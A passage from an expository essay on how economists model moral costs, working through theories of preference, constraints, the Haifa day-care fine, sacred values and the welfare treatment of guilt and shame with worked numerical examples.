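Economists usually reply that utility only represents choices. If the driver pays for the car park, the car park has the higher utility, whether she fears guilt, respects the law or thinks of her children. Her moral cost of $12 is then only the price at which she would switch, and it doesn't have to be a feeling.

Sen anticipated this reply and called the approach "definitional egoism". Under it, a selfish person, a "raving altruist" and a "class conscious militant" all maximise their own utility, as long as their choices are consistent. Sen accepts that the theory fails if choices are inconsistent, but objects that it explains behaviour by preferences and then defines preferences by behaviour.

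Isaac (1995), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, defends putting moral motives into the utility function, but agrees that maximisation predicts nothing until an economist specifies what people care about. Isaac thinks the standard theory fits someone who values following a rule and weighs that value against everything else in each situation, but limits the defence when someone applies the rule without considering anything that could justify an exception. An economist can still write a utility function for her if her choices are consistent, but it won't describe how she decides.

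In *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, Hausman (2012) defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, meaning a person's judgement of which option is better once she has counted everything that matters to her. He rejects defining preference as expected advantage or as choice. Choice is a poor definition because people make mistakes. A driver who parks in a forbidden space because the sign has fallen down has chosen that space, but she doesn't prefer breaking the rule.

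On Hausman's definition of preferences, a committed person follows her preferences even when she knowingly makes herself worse off. The moral cost is the weight the norm has in her judgement. The $5.66 that Krupka and Weber estimated could reflect guilt, duty or a mixture. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) argues that Hausman's definition is wrong and that economics doesn't need an explicit one. But without one, it is unclear what a moral cost measures beyond the choices themselves.

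### Striking options out

A constraint removes options before a person compares them. *Modeling exogenous moral norms* (Tippit, 2014) reviews several models of this kind. In one, by Joseph Heath, a person first discards impossible options, then forbidden ones, and picks the remaining option with the best results.

Heath also gives a formula that adds an action's appropriateness to the expected utility of its outcomes. An appropriateness of zero means the action is forbidden. The two methods can give different results, as they do with Heath's own numbers.

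| Action | Appropriateness | Expected utility of outcomes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| B | 6 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| C | 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Someone who rules out C, the forbidden action, and then compares only outcomes chooses B, but the formula selects A. If the outcomes of C were worth 8 more, the formula would select C. The formula therefore describes a moral cost, not a constraint.

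Strict constraints also give no guidance when every option breaks a rule, a situation Timur Kuran calls moral overload. Suppose a woman believes she must give her parents at least $60 a week and spend at least $60 on her children, but she has only $100. If she rules out every forbidden option, she has none left. Kuran lets people break a constraint at a cost, which may depend on how far they fall short. She can then choose the least bad way to divide the $100.

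Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina propose that a benefit can override a prohibition if it passes a threshold. A threshold can also lead to a different choice than a cost would. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, a doctor can achieve a net benefit of 5 by being honest or 12 by lying, and the threshold for lying is 10. The lie passes the threshold, so she lies if she picks the permitted act with the greatest net benefit. If the 10 is instead a moral cost, subtracting it from 12 leaves 2, which is less than 5, so she is honest.

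### Infinite costs and the continuity axiom

When outcomes are certain, an infinite moral cost leads to the same choices as removing the forbidden options, if at least one permitted option remains. A finite cost has the same effect if it exceeds the most a person could gain by breaking the rule.

Under risk, an infinite cost violates the continuity axiom of expected utility. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. The axiom requires some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. However bad C is, she must therefore be willing to accept a small enough chance of it to try for A instead of settling for B. People behave this way even when C is death, for example when they drive across town to save a few dollars.

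Let A be an honest gain of $10, B no change, and C a violation that brings no money and has a moral cost of M dollars. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise when 10p = M(1 − p), so the highest chance of a violation she will accept is 10/(M + 10).

| Moral cost of the violation | Highest chance of a violation she accepts |
|---|---|
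| $12 | 45% |
| $1,000 | 1% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Infinite | None |

If violating a norm has an infinite cost, any gamble that could end in a violation has an expected utility of minus infinity, so no p satisfies the axiom. The person would refuse any act that had any chance of violating the norm, however much good it might do. A driver with an infinite cost of illegal parking couldn't park on the street, because a sign might be missing. She couldn't use the car park either if there were one chance in a million that its owner had no permit. Both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the model can't rank the safer one higher.

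She could instead rank options by their chance of a violation and use money only to break ties. Economists call these preferences lexicographic, because they work like alphabetical order. She would now choose the safer option, but her preferences would still violate continuity. She would give up all her money to cut the risk from two in a million to one in a million.

A rule could also forbid an act only if the chance of a violation is above, say, 5%. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out a difficulty with such rules in 2006. Suppose two acts each carry an independent 4% chance of a violation. The rule permits each act but forbids a plan to do both, because the chance of at least one violation is then 1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%. What a person may do therefore depends on whether she counts her conduct as one act or two.

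A large finite cost avoids all of these problems, but it implies that a large enough sum would persuade her to break the rule, which someone with an absolute prohibition denies.

### Wanting to know and wanting an excuse

Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, looks for a difference in behaviour between people who care about harm and people who follow a rule against it. A shopper, for example, would get $4 of enjoyment from grapes that may come from a farm that exploits its workers. If she has moral preferences, she counts that harm as $10 multiplied by its probability, so she buys the grapes if the probability is at most 40%. If she has a moral constraint, she thinks only of her own enjoyment but refuses to buy when the probability is above 40%. As long as their beliefs are fixed, the two kinds of shopper make identical choices.

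They differ when they can find out more. Suppose the chance of exploitation is 30% and the shopper can learn the truth for free:

| | Value of buying without checking | Value of checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Moral preferences | 4 − 0.3 × 10 = $1 | 0.7 × 4 = $2.80 |
| Moral constraint | $4 | 0.7 × 4 = $2.80 |

The shopper with moral preferences checks and never causes harm. The shopper with a constraint already has permission to buy and doesn't want to lose it, so she avoids checking and causes harm 30% of the time.

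If the initial chance that the farm exploits its workers is 60%, the shopper with a constraint needs reassuring evidence before she can buy. In the extreme case where she can choose any evidence, she picks a source that reassures her just enough. Two-thirds of the time it lowers the probability to exactly 40%, and otherwise it proves that the farm exploits its workers. She then buys two-thirds of the time and causes harm 27% of the time. Rabin proves that, whatever information costs, a shopper with a constraint is at least as likely to cause harm as one with the matching moral preferences.

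The models also make different predictions about people who ignore free information and are then shown it anyway. Under moral preferences, the information has no effect, because people ignored it only because it wouldn't have changed their choice. Under a constraint, it can change what they do. The later experiment with hidden payoffs supports the constraint, since far more dictators were fair when they saw the payoffs from the start than when they had to click to see them.

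But a cost can produce the same behaviour if it isn't proportional to the probability of harm. Suppose the shopper's moral cost is $10 times the square of the probability. Buying without checking is then worth $4 − $10 × 0.3² = $3.10, more than the $2.80 from checking, so she also prefers not to know. Avoiding information is therefore evidence against a cost proportional to expected harm, but it doesn't prove that people strike out options.

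Rabin also shows that the difference largely disappears if people hold themselves fully responsible for how they gather information. People seem to vary in how far they do this. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) reports experiments with more than 9,000 participants, in which over 40% preferred conditions that made it easier to distort their beliefs, even at a cost, while 30% preferred conditions that made it harder. Rabin's basic constraint model fits the first group but not the second, because someone only looking for an excuse has no reason to make excuses harder to find.

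### Values people refuse to sell

If some norms are absolute, we would expect some people to refuse to break them at any price. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, tested this with 43 adults and 62 pairs of opposing statements, which ranged from preferring Coke or Pepsi to believing in God or being willing to kill an innocent person. Participants chose the statement in each pair that was true of them. For each answer, they could then name a selling price from $1 to $100 or refuse to sell. For each answer they priced, they rolled dice to get a number up to 100. If the number was above their price, they sold the answer for that many dollars. At the end they signed a document that listed the opposite of every answer they had sold.

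On average, participants put 59% of their answers up for sale, but individuals ranged from 8% to 100%. Most either asked for $1 or refused to sell. When 28 of them answered the questions again 6 to 14 months later, 96% of the answers they had refused to sell were unchanged. They said they had based 73% of these answers on right and wrong, compared with 28% of the answers they had been willing to sell.

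Thirty-two of the participants had read the statements in a brain scanner before they knew about the auction. Statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in two areas, one linked to judgements of right and wrong and the other to recalling rules. Statements they later offered for sale produced more activity in areas linked to costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process "sacred" values as rules rather than by weighing costs and benefits.

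The auction is weak evidence that these values have no price, because participants received the average over all their answers, sold and unsold. With 62 answers, selling one at the $100 limit added only $1.61 ($100 ÷ 62) to a participant's pay. A refusal shows little more than that the participant wouldn't sign a false statement for about that amount. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, since few people asked for prices close to $100, but those prices came from people who were willing to sell and are little guide to those who refused.

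The scans don't settle the question either. They suggest that people recalled a rule when they read a statement, but no money was offered at that point. Even someone who treats a rule as a cost has to recall it before she can weigh it against money.

Other studies suggest that people overstate how absolute their values are. Berns and colleagues' participants were more willing to sell their answers for real money than they had been to accept hypothetical money for changing the corresponding behaviour, although signing a document is also a smaller step than changing behaviour. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in a 2000 study that people who had called a value absolute often accepted a trade-off when the harm was small or unlikely compared with the benefit. The continuity axiom requires such trade-offs, and an infinite cost would rule them out.

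Money can also make a compromise less acceptable. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported surveys of Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals. Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, adding a material benefit to the deal increased anger and support for violence. A fixed moral cost can't explain this, because the benefit should offset part of that cost. A strict constraint doesn't explain it either, because a forbidden deal should be equally forbidden with or without the benefit. A moral cost that varies with the terms of the deal could explain it if accepting the benefit turns a painful concession into a sale, which is a worse violation.

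### Duties as rankings of outcomes

Philosophers similarly debate whether a theory of duty can be rewritten as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. Suppose Ann can prevent five strangers from lying by telling one lie herself. If all lies are equally bad, the best outcome has the fewest lies, so bringing it about requires her to lie, which a duty not to lie forbids.

James Dreier argued in 1993 that a ranking of outcomes can represent such a duty if each person has her own ranking. In Ann's ranking, an outcome where she lies can be worse than one where five other people lie. If the duty forbids Ann to lie today even to prevent herself from telling five lies tomorrow, her ranking must also give special weight to what she does now. Moral costs in economics already work much like this, because the driver bears a cost for her own illegal parking but none for a stranger's.

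Douglas Portmore gives a general method for rewriting a theory of duty in terms of how good outcomes are. Any factor relevant to whether an act is right under the original theory becomes relevant to how good the outcome is under the new one. He argues that every plausible theory of duty can be rewritten this way without changing which acts are permitted or forbidden.

Campbell Brown replied in 2011 that if every moral theory counts as consequentialist, the word means nothing. Brown's stricter definition requires one ranking for everybody, which excludes Ann's special concern with her own lies. It also requires that a person always has at least one permissible option, so a theory on which the woman with $100 does wrong however she divides it isn't consequentialist either. Economists don't need a shared ranking, since they give each person her own utility function. But if a person picks the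 option with the highest utility, her utility function can't also show that the option was wrong unless the economist keeps the moral cost as a separate term.

In a 2010 article, Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele ask whether standard decision theory is biased towards consequentialism. They conclude that it can accommodate some plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories but has more trouble with others. They add that even a model that selects the right acts may misrepresent why people do them. For example, one person may keep a promise because she ranks breaking her word as a very bad outcome, while another may keep it because she thinks the promise has already settled what she should do.

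## Using moral costs in policy and welfare judgements

An economist can use an estimated moral cost to predict how people will respond to a policy or to judge whether the policy leaves them better off. Whether the driver's $12 moral cost is a feeling of guilt or a judgement of duty matters a great deal for judging her welfare, but not for predicting her behaviour. Prediction is still difficult because a policy can change the moral cost itself.

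### A fine that increased lateness

In the parking example, an expected fine of $5 and a moral cost of $6 added up to $11. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, reported a case where adding a fine made lateness more common. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, these centres dropped the fine without explanation.

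| Weeks | Late pick-ups per week, six centres with the fine | Late pick-ups per week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (fine in force) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 (fine in force) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 (after the fine) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The fine made each late pick-up $2.70 more expensive, so lateness could rise only if the fine also removed a deterrent that mattered more than $2.70 to some parents, perhaps guilt. Suppose arriving late is worth $5 to a father, but guilt about imposing on the teacher would bother him as much as losing $6, so he comes on time. Once there is a fine, he sees the teacher's extra time as a service he can buy. He no longer feels guilty, and he pays $2.70 for something worth $5 to him.

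Alternatively, the same father might never have felt guilty, and the fine might have removed fear instead. The contract didn't mention lateness, so he might have worried that the owner would expel his child if he came late too often. If he put the chance at 3% and the cost of finding another centre at $200, lateness had an expected cost of $6. He then infers from the small fine that the owner is mild and that $2.70 is the worst that can happen.

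The second explanation accounts more easily for the last four weeks, because parents who have learned that the owner is mild have no reason to forget it when the fine ends. If the fine had removed guilt, ending it should have made the teacher's help a favour again. Parents took only two or three weeks to react to the fine, so slow learning is a poor explanation for four weeks without any decline in lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest an additional norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", but admit that they need three norms to explain three facts.

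Gneezy and Rustichini also cite their own experiment, in which fear of expulsion can't have played a part. Participants received 60 shekels for coming and then answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those offered an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. A tiny payment may therefore change how people see a task, but this is only indirect evidence about the parents. They conclude that their data can't rule out either explanation.

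### Later evidence on late parents

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In remarks that Econlib quotes, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) responded to some of his suggestions. It repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks, with managers who agreed to take his calls. Lateness rose again in the six centres with a fine. This time it rose further, by a statistically significant amount, after the fine ended.

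The second study also recorded each family's lateness. The fine had the largest effect on families who had often been late before. That fits the fear explanation slightly better, since these families had the most reason to worry about expulsion, but they may also have had the most use for extra time. Unlike the families in both field studies, respondents to online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre said they would be late less often under a fine, and they returned to their earlier answers when it ended.

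Unlike in Haifa, late pick-ups fell after Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining late parents at its 32 children's leisure centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report a fall of about 40%, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The 2012 figure is extrapolated from the 11 centres that had kept full records. In those centres, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 to 157, though they rose in three of the centres. There was no control group, so some of the fall could have other causes.

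The French fine differed from the Israeli one in several ways. It cost €1 to €10 for each quarter of an hour, depending on family income, so an hour's delay could cost a rich family €40. The town could also exclude children whose parents were repeatedly late. It spent a year planning the scheme with a group that included parents, and its letters emphasised the burden on staff rather than the financial cost. Deschamps and Pénin think all of this helped. But because the town introduced everything at once, they can't tell from their data whether the scheme worked by preserving parents' guilt, by preserving their fear of exclusion or just by charging enough.

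Someone designing a fine can't safely assume that a moral cost estimated beforehand will remain once the fine is introduced. If the fine removes guilt equivalent to $6, a $2.70 fine will encourage violations because it is smaller than the guilt it replaces, while a $10 fine will still deter them.

### When prices change moral values

Prices can also affect moral costs more gradually, by changing what people get used to doing. Östling (2009), in *Economic Influences on Moral Values*, models a consumer who thinks some goods are immoral to buy. She feels uneasy when she buys them, but can reduce the unease by persuading herself that they are less bad. This self-deception also lowers her utility, by an amount that increases with the square of how far she moves from her original view.

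In a simplified version with one immoral good, she chooses how much to buy, x, and her moral value, m, to maximise

U = u(x) − mx − δ(μ − m)²

Here u(x) is what she gets from the good after paying for it, μ is her original moral value, and δ is how hard she finds it to deceive herself. The best moral value for her is

m = μ − x/(2δ)

as long as this is not negative. The more she buys, the less immoral she considers it.

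Suppose a woman who cares about the climate originally puts the moral cost of each flight at $100, and δ is 0.05. If she takes two flights a year, she lowers that figure to $80. If cheaper tickets lead her to take five, she lowers it to $50. An economist who measured her moral cost at the old prices would expect a further flight to carry a moral cost of $80, and so would underestimate how much more she would fly. Östling similarly argues that leaving aviation fuel untaxed makes people both fly more and become more tolerant of the pollution from flying.

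If people buy more of an immoral good as they get richer, the model predicts that higher incomes make them more tolerant of it. Östling found support for this in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, but describes the evidence as preliminary. Income could also affect attitudes in other ways. For example, richer people can better afford to act morally when doing so is expensive.

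This model can't explain why the Haifa fine increased lateness, because in the model a higher price reduces the behaviour and makes people judge it more harshly. But it might help to explain why lateness stayed high. Parents who had been coming late for weeks, for whatever reason, may have persuaded themselves that it was acceptable. This explanation requires the new attitude to last, which a single-period model can't show.

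### When guilt is worth instilling

If policies and upbringing can change moral costs, how large should those costs be? Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Moral Rules and the Moral Sentiments*, treat guilt and feelings of virtue as tools for discouraging harm. In their model, an act benefits the person who does it and harms others. A person who would feel guilty acts only if the benefit exceeds the guilt. Social welfare is the sum of everyone's benefits and feelings of virtue, minus the harm, the guilt people actually feel and the cost of teaching them to feel it.

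Guilt that always deters an act causes no suffering, because nobody ever feels it. If society could instil a different amount of guilt for every situation, it would instil guilt only where this prevented a harmful act. But people learn broad rules, such as not to lie, which cover both harmful and useful lies. Some people then lie anyway and feel guilty, and others refrain from lies that would have done more good than harm.

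Suppose 100 people can each commit an act that does $10 of harm. Eighty would gain $4 from it and 20 would gain $13, so the gain exceeds the harm only for the 20. The table shows the effect of instilling the same guilt in everyone, excluding the cost of teaching it. In the last column, 20 people would gain $4 and 80 would gain $13.

| Guilt instilled | Who still acts | Welfare gain if 80 gain $4 and 20 gain $13 | Welfare gain if 20 gain $4 and 80 gain $13 |
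|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Those who gain $13 | 80 × $6 − 20 × $5 = $380 | 20 × $6 − 80 × $5 = −$280 |
| $14 | Nobody | 80 × $6 − 20 × $3 = $420 | 20 × $6 − 80 × $3 = −$120 |

In the first case, guilt is worth instilling if teaching it costs less than the gain. The stronger guilt raises welfare more, even though it prevents 20 useful acts, because nobody ends up feeling it. In the second case, guilt lowers welfare at either level. More generally, Kaplow and Shavell conclude that guilt is a poor tool when most people would misbehave despite it, because they would then suffer the guilt.

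Virtue is a better motive than guilt for heroic acts such as risking one's life to rescue a stranger. Few people would take that risk, so making everyone else feel guilty would cause a lot of misery and save few lives. Praising the rescuers takes little effort and adds to their welfare. For everyday duties, guilt works better. Most people never shove others out of their way, and Kaplow and Shavell assume that people have a limited capacity for moral feelings, so making them feel virtuous every time they didn't shove someone would waste that capacity. Kaplow and Shavell describe their assumptions about this capacity and the cost of teaching as plausible but speculative.

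### Measuring shame and pride in money

Governments and charities can deliberately create shame and pride by publishing what people do. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) measured these feelings in experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour by asking participants how much they would pay to have their performance made public or kept private. This measures concern about image rather than guilt, but it addresses the same policy question.

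Public recognition improved behaviour in all the experiments. High performers gained significantly from it and low performers lost significantly, so an average can hide large effects in both directions. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the results of the charitable task from the original data and found them robust.

Whether public recognition is a good policy depends partly on how strong shame is compared with pride. Suppose three gym members make two, five and eight visits a month, and the gym publishes the numbers. If members feel $1 of pride for each visit above the average of five and $1 of shame for each visit below it, their payoffs are −$3, $0 and $3, which add up to zero. If shame is twice as strong as pride, the payoffs are −$6, $0 and $3, a total loss of $3. The extra exercise would then have to be worth more than $3 to justify publishing the numbers. A $3 fine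 would deter without the same loss, because it transfers the money to someone else.

### Does a moral cost count as a loss?

Butera and colleagues, like Kaplow and Shavell, count these feelings as part of welfare. Guilt and shame are unpleasant, and people give up money to avoid them. The fundraising study counted the discomfort of refusing a solicitor as a loss to the household for the same reason. Economists normally measure how bad something is for a person by what she would pay to avoid it, without asking whether her reasons are good. Ignoring moral costs can also seem callous. A nurse whose hospital makes her turn patients away may suffer for years, even if her pay and hours don't change.

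The opposing view is that a moral cost may represent only a judgement of duty. If the driver pays for the car park out of what Sen calls commitment, she might not feel any worse if she parked illegally. Counting the $12 as part of her welfare would treat her opinion about right and wrong as a benefit to her. It would also count a fall in moral costs as a welfare gain, so a government could raise measured welfare by convincing factory owners that their pollution was harmless, even if they then polluted slightly more.

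Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge part of this problem. Their predictions require only that people act as if they were avoiding guilt, but they note that a sense of right and wrong might instead override the ordinary weighing of pleasure and pain. If so, they say, it is unclear whether such choices are a guide to well-being.

Whether guilt is counted as a welfare loss can reverse the verdict on a policy. Suppose ten parents at a day-care centre come late each week because lateness is worth $8 to each of them, more than the $6 of guilt they feel. Ten others would gain only $4 each from coming late, so guilt keeps them punctual. Each late pick-up costs the teacher $5 in lost time. The centre then starts charging $3 for lateness and gives the money to the teacher. Everyone's guilt disappears, and all 20 parents come late. The charge raises total weekly welfare from −$30 to $20 if guilt is counted,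 but lowers it from $30 to $20 if guilt is left out.

| | Weekly change if guilt doesn't count | Weekly change if guilt counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten parents who were already late | −$30 | +$30 |
| Ten parents who are newly late | +$10 | +$10 |
| Teacher | +$10 | +$10 |
| Total | −$10 | +$50 |

If guilt is not counted, the policy is a mistake, because it encourages ten more late pick-ups that are worth $4 to the parents and cost the teacher $5. Counting the $60 of guilt that the first ten parents no longer feel makes the policy a clear improvement.

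A compromise is to count only the part of the moral cost that people feel. If the $6 consists of $2 of discomfort and $4 of duty, the policy gains $20 − $10 = $10. It breaks even when the discomfort is $1, so an economist who knows that at least a sixth of the moral cost is discomfort can approve the policy without knowing the exact split.

### Why choices can't settle the question

Choices alone don't reveal how much of a moral cost is a feeling. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) shows that this is true even when people can pay to avoid a decision. In its example, Norma has to divide some money with a friend. She would love someone else to give her all of it, but she would feel guilty about taking it herself, so she always splits it equally. If she could hand the decision to someone who was certain to give her everything, she would feel responsible for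 that too, and would refuse. Every choice she makes suggests that she prefers an equal split, yet she would be happier if she got all the money without having any say in it.

In general, an economist who sees only a person's choices can't tell whether giving her a decision made her better or worse off. Let U(X, x) be her utility from choosing x when the available options are X. Adding any amount W(X) that depends only on the options changes how good it is to face the decision but not which option she picks, so the economist can't work out W(X) from her choices.

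Bernheim and colleagues therefore combine choices with questions about feelings. In an online experiment, they asked people what they expected to feel under each possible division of money, including guilt and satisfaction with the money. They used people's choices in dictator games to estimate the weight of each feeling. These weights let them compare the value of a division when a person chose it with its value when a computer chose it for her.

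People were better off with any given division when the computer chose it and didn't reveal the alternative. The difference was larger for unequal divisions, as one would expect if choosing them caused guilt. An economist who relied on dictators' choices would therefore overestimate how much they benefit from an equal division that someone else imposes. The economist might even conclude that dictators prefer the equal division when they would be happier with the unequal one.

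The method depends on people predicting and reporting their feelings accurately. It also assumes that whatever matters to a person affects how she feels, so it gives no weight to a duty that she would follow without feeling better or worse. Someone who thinks that fulfilling such duties is part of a good life would reject the measure even if the reports were accurate.

The results also raise doubts about studies, such as the fundraising study, that infer the cost of a moral decision from what people pay to avoid it. Bernheim and colleagues found that having a way out made sharing less attractive, and that having the chance to share made the way out less attractive. Unless these two effects cancel out, what people pay to avoid being asked doesn't measure the cost of being asked. In their experiment, this measure usually understated how much people benefited from the chance to share. If the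 same is true of people answering the door to a fundraiser, the estimated loss of $1.10 per household is too high.
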